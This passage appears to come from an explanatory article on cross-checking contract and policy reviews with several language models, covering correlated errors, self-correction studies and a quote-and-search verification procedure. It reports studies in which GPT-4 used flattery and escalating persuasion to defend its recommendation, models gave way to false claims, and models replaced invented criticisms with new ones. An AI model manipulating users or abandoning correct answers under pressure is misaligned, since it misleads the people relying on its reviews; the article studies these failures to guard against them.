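Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

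A checker's accuracy usually matters more than its developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to label each statement from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements labelled true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

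If two checkers each accept 10% of invented quotations and citations, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, the formula gives 4.2% as the share that both accept. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 3.3%, while halving each checker's error rate instead reduces it to 2.0%. A user choosing a second model should therefore avoid picking a weak one merely because it comes from another company.

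Having each model read the document before the models communicate prevents the spread that Jamshidi describes. It does not prevent errors that the models already have in common, since Kohli's judges worked separately and still made the same mistakes.

Switching models doesn't fix badly extracted text, which is a reason to give one model the page images and another the extracted text. The correlation studies gave all their models the same text, so they don't show how much this would help.

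Asking models about a statement and its opposite can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. A model might accept both "The policy names someone who can place legal holds" and "The policy names nobody who can place legal holds". One of these must be false, so the model has made a mistake, and if two models accept both statements, they share it. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' text answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

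The most dependable remedy is to settle disputes by checking the source instead of taking a vote. In Kohli's main test, the majority of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment whose design document reviewers could copy. When the models have only earlier assistants' reports to work from, they must reconcile them, but in a verification step, ordinary software reads the original record and enters its value without any model's approval.

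Checking the source only when models disagree would miss the errors they share. Scarinci and colleagues found 12 wrong labels by having an expert recheck 400 cases that their system had accepted automatically. Someone reviewing a contract can do the same on a smaller scale. Even when the models agree, the reviewer can check the contract for statements where an error would be serious, such as deadlines, sums of money and claims that the contract lacks a protection.

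## What models do when shown a contradiction

A user who finds that two reviews conflict may tell one of the models and ask it to look again. Pointing out the contradiction does not force the model to correct itself, though people often assume it does. The user's message is added to the model's context, and the model generates a probable reply, which may have little to do with the document.

Suppose a model has written that Appendix C of the made-up policy sets fines for late deletion, and the user objects that another review lists only Appendix A. The model could respond in four ways:

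| Response | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| It rereads and corrects | The only appendix is Appendix A, which contains "The General Counsel places and lifts legal holds." My comment was wrong. |
| It withdraws without rereading | You're right, and I apologise. There is no Appendix C. |
| It defends the invention | Appendix C is at the end of the policy and clearly sets the fines. |
| It replaces the invention with another | I meant Appendix B, which sets the fines. |

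The first two replies are both right about Appendix C, but only the first is evidence about the document, because it includes a sentence the user can look up. The second is an apology that repeats the user's claim, and the model could have written it even if the policy did have an Appendix C and the other review had missed it.

When the whole policy is in the context, the model has it available for every token it generates, so it doesn't reread by turning back to a page as a person would. An exact quotation is the best visible sign that the reply draws on the relevant passage. If the model opens files with tools, the log also shows whether it opened the policy after the challenge.

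### Removing both sides of a contradiction

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on repairing contradictions. Models wrote encyclopedia-style descriptions from memory, without any documents. For each sentence, the researchers had the same model write an alternative from the same starting point. They then asked a model whether the two sentences contradicted each other and, if so, told it to remove the conflicting information. After three rounds, they deleted any sentence that still caused a conflict.

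The test of this method covered 360 descriptions written by four models. When ChatGPT checked its own descriptions, 84.2% of the contradictions it flagged were real, and it caught 83.2% of the real ones. When ChatGPT made the repairs, the method removed 76.3% to 89.5% of the contradictions, depending on which model had written the text.

In one case, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957. The repaired sentence, "William T. Freeman was born in the United States," gave no date. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both conflicting sentences were false, so keeping one of them would usually have left an error in the text.

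Deleting the disputed detail can also remove correct information. One description called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles, and the alternative sentence correctly called it the fourth. The repaired text kept only the release date. Mündler and colleagues' measure of retained information would not reflect this loss, because they count any sentence that causes no contradiction as informative.

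This is withdrawal without rereading. It makes some sense when there is no document to reread, but in a document review it throws away answers the user could have had. If one review of the policy says staff must report a breach immediately and another says within 24 hours, deleting both loses the correct limit, which is in Section 5.

### Errors in the model's own words

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct their own errors less readily than the same errors from someone else. Each test had a question and a wrong answer or faulty solution. In one version, Tsui put the error in the user's message. In the other, Tsui put it at the start of the model's own reply and had the model continue from there.

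Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On easy questions, one small DeepSeek model reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when the user had made the error, but 46.2% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 49% (1 − 0.462/0.906). The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies.

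Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Further training on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0% in a small Llama model. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, without further training.

The effect of "Wait" is a reason for caution, because the word contains no information about the question. It helped in these tests, but every test had an error to find, so the results don't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

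The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that Tsui planted. When models had made errors themselves and left them uncorrected, they fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them after the errors were presented as the user's. Moving a doubtful statement into a new conversation may therefore remove one obstacle without improving accuracy much. However, these were questions in mathematics and general knowledge, and a model with a contract in its context can look for the answer there.

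### A fresh conversation or another model

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original conversation with reviews in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 combines the first two columns of figures into one score.

| Where the review took place | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
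|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New conversation, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A second review in the same conversation gave the worst results. A review in a new conversation containing only the text was clearly better, although the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. The new conversation also did slightly better than a first review in the same conversation, but that difference could be chance. An earlier version of the paper claimed the difference was real, but Song later excluded one set of results after failing to confirm that they were unedited model output.

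In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same 30 pieces to three models from OpenAI and Google. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better or worse than one by Opus in a new conversation. But one review by Opus and one by another model together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Opus.

Even this result doesn't establish that mixing models helps, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, was no better than Opus reviewing its own work. A capable model in a new conversation is a reasonable choice for checking a disputed statement, even if that model wrote the statement.

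Both of Song's experiments measured how well models find errors that nobody has pointed out. They don't show what a model does when a user tells it about a specific contradiction.

### When the model defends its answer

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied direct challenges to GPT-4 in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 were probably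 those who questioned the output.

GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. It first added statistics and other material to support its recommendation. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and said it was making an effort, but kept its conclusion. After more questioning, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the consultant.

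An apology therefore doesn't show that a model has changed its answer or checked it. However, some of the replies may have been misclassified. The researchers treated one reply that included "it seems you did not provide any financial data" as deflecting responsibility, but if the consultant had left out the data, that answer was correct and useful. When a model reports that there is no Appendix C, that may also be true of the text it received.

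Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the researchers tested a model from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. The second objection limits what the study shows about invented text. A consultant and a model can reasonably disagree about which clothing brand deserves investment, and a person might defend a recommendation similarly, but whether a policy has an Appendix C is a matter of fact. The study is good evidence that a challenge can lead a model to argue more instead of reconsidering, but it doesn't show how often a model defends a statement that its own source disproves.

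### When the model gives way

Models also give in to false statements. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, from the University of Arizona, describes tests of seven models in long conversations with repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so they gave up a correct answer at least once.

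In the same study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors when given a second chance. That result alone doesn't establish that they are good at self-correction, because a model that changed its answer whenever anyone questioned it might get the same score, and it would also change its correct answers.

Some replies were hard to score. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the easiest model to persuade, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably. All seven models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones.

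A model can change correct answers to wrong ones even when the user makes no false claim. Song cites Huang and colleagues, who found that asking models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback could make their answers worse. If accuracy falls after such a request, the model must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The evidence is therefore mixed. GPT-4 defended a business recommendation, while the models in the Arizona tests gave way on matters of fact, and these tasks are too different to tell which fault is more common. A user who challenges a model's comment on a contract can't tell from the model's tone alone whether the comment is right.

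### Invented criticisms that collapse

In *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026), the lawyer Yule Guttenbeil describes asking AI tools to attack carefully written documents. The tools usually listed weaknesses that the documents had already addressed, and sometimes listed the same point as both a strength and a weakness. When Guttenbeil objected, the model replied that it had not properly engaged with the text. After three to five rounds of objections, it dropped the invented criticisms.

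The criticisms were probably false. Guttenbeil knew the documents and could see that they already answered the criticisms. Someone who had never read them couldn't have told this from the model's withdrawal, because a model can also withdraw sound criticisms when a user persists. To learn anything from the withdrawal, a user would have to press just as hard on criticisms known to be right and see whether the model withdrew those too.

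The model generated this admission in reply to an accusation, a weakness it shares with the admission Sánchez received from Claude Fable 5. Guttenbeil also found the later answers more accurate. They may be, but by the fourth round the user has told the model a good deal about the document's contents, and the model can use those corrections without rereading the text.

In Guttenbeil's account, the model also gave the fourth response, replacing one criticism with a smaller one. It retreated to "ever narrower gaps" before giving up. Axios remarks in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that a chatbot often follows an admission of a mistake with another error. The blogger's correcting agents described earlier also added new inventions while fixing old ones. The complaint is familiar, but no published experiment appears to have measured how often this happens in document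 review. Any replacement is a new statement, so it needs checking from the beginning.

### A correction step that tests the text

A better procedure hides the user's opinion from the model and asks for something that software can check:

1. **State the dispute neutrally.** Start a new conversation with the document. Give the conflicting statements without saying who wrote them or which one seems right.
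2. **Ask for the passage.** Require the exact words that settle the point and their section or page, or the answer "not found".
3. **Search for it.** Run the verbatim check on the words and on the place.
4. **Read it.** Decide whether the passage supports either statement.
5. **Record the change.** Keep the original statement, the reply, the result of the search and the final decision.

The new conversation matters because the model can't see its earlier answer there. The order of the statements could still influence the reply, so for an important point it's worth asking again with the order reversed. "Not found" has to be an acceptable answer because a model that must produce a passage may invent one. Guttenbeil similarly advises telling the model that finding no weakness is better than making one up, but warns that this doesn't always work.

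For the disputed appendix, the request could be: "One statement is that Appendix C sets fines for late deletion. Another is that Appendix A is the only appendix. Copy any heading or sentence that settles this, with its place, or answer 'not found'." Here are four possible replies about the fines:

| Reply | Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Not found" | The headings include no Appendix C, and the policy mentions no fines or penalties | Delete the comment and record a corrected error |
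| "Late deletion incurs a fine", in Appendix C | Neither the words nor the appendix exists | Delete the comment and record a defended invention |
| "The company deletes customer records within 90 days of account closure", in Section 3 | The words are there, but they set no fine | Delete the comment and record a replacement that failed at support |
| A sentence about fines from a scanned Appendix C | The search fails, but the page is in the original PDF | Keep the comment, repair the text extraction and record a false alarm |

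The last row assumes a different copy of the policy, one that really has an Appendix C.

In the first row, the decision rests on the list of headings, which shows that there is no Appendix C. The model's "not found" isn't enough, since a model can overlook a passage. To confirm that the policy sets no fines anywhere, a reviewer would need to search for related words such as "penalty" or read the whole policy.

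The same procedure protects true statements from being withdrawn. Suppose one review correctly states that the General Counsel can place legal holds, and another states that the policy names nobody who can. A model that deferred to the user might withdraw the correct statement. The procedure requires it to copy "The General Counsel places and lifts legal holds" from Appendix A, and a search of the policy finds that sentence. If the model answers "not found" instead, searching the policy for the original review's quotation will still find it.

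The record should show what changed and why. Song's revised paper does this well. The first version said Tsui had found that the blind spot rose from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became more complex. Song later checked every citation against its source and found that Tsui's paper did not contain those figures. The revised version gives the false figures, states what Tsui reported, and notes that Song removed the claim. Song doesn't explain how the figures got into the first version, but a reader can still verify the correction in Tsui's paper without relying on Song's memory or a model's apology.

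### Counting corrected errors and abandoned truths

Anyone measuring how well models respond to a challenge has to count both the errors they correct and the true statements they withdraw. Suppose a user challenges 20 statements, ten false and ten true. One model withdraws all 20, and another withdraws seven of the false statements and one of the true ones. The first model corrects a larger share of the errors, 100% compared with 70%, but it also withdraws all ten true statements, while the second keeps nine of them.

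As with flagged citations, the balance between errors removed and true statements lost also depends on how common the errors are. A model that withdraws 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones will, on average, remove nine errors and lose one true statement if ten of the 20 statements are false. If only two are false, it will remove 1.8 errors and lose 1.8 true statements.

A fair test would challenge the model in the same words on statements that a person has already checked against the document, some true and some false. A user can do this with a handful of comments from an earlier review. If the model withdraws the true ones about as often as the false ones, a withdrawal is almost no evidence that a statement is false.
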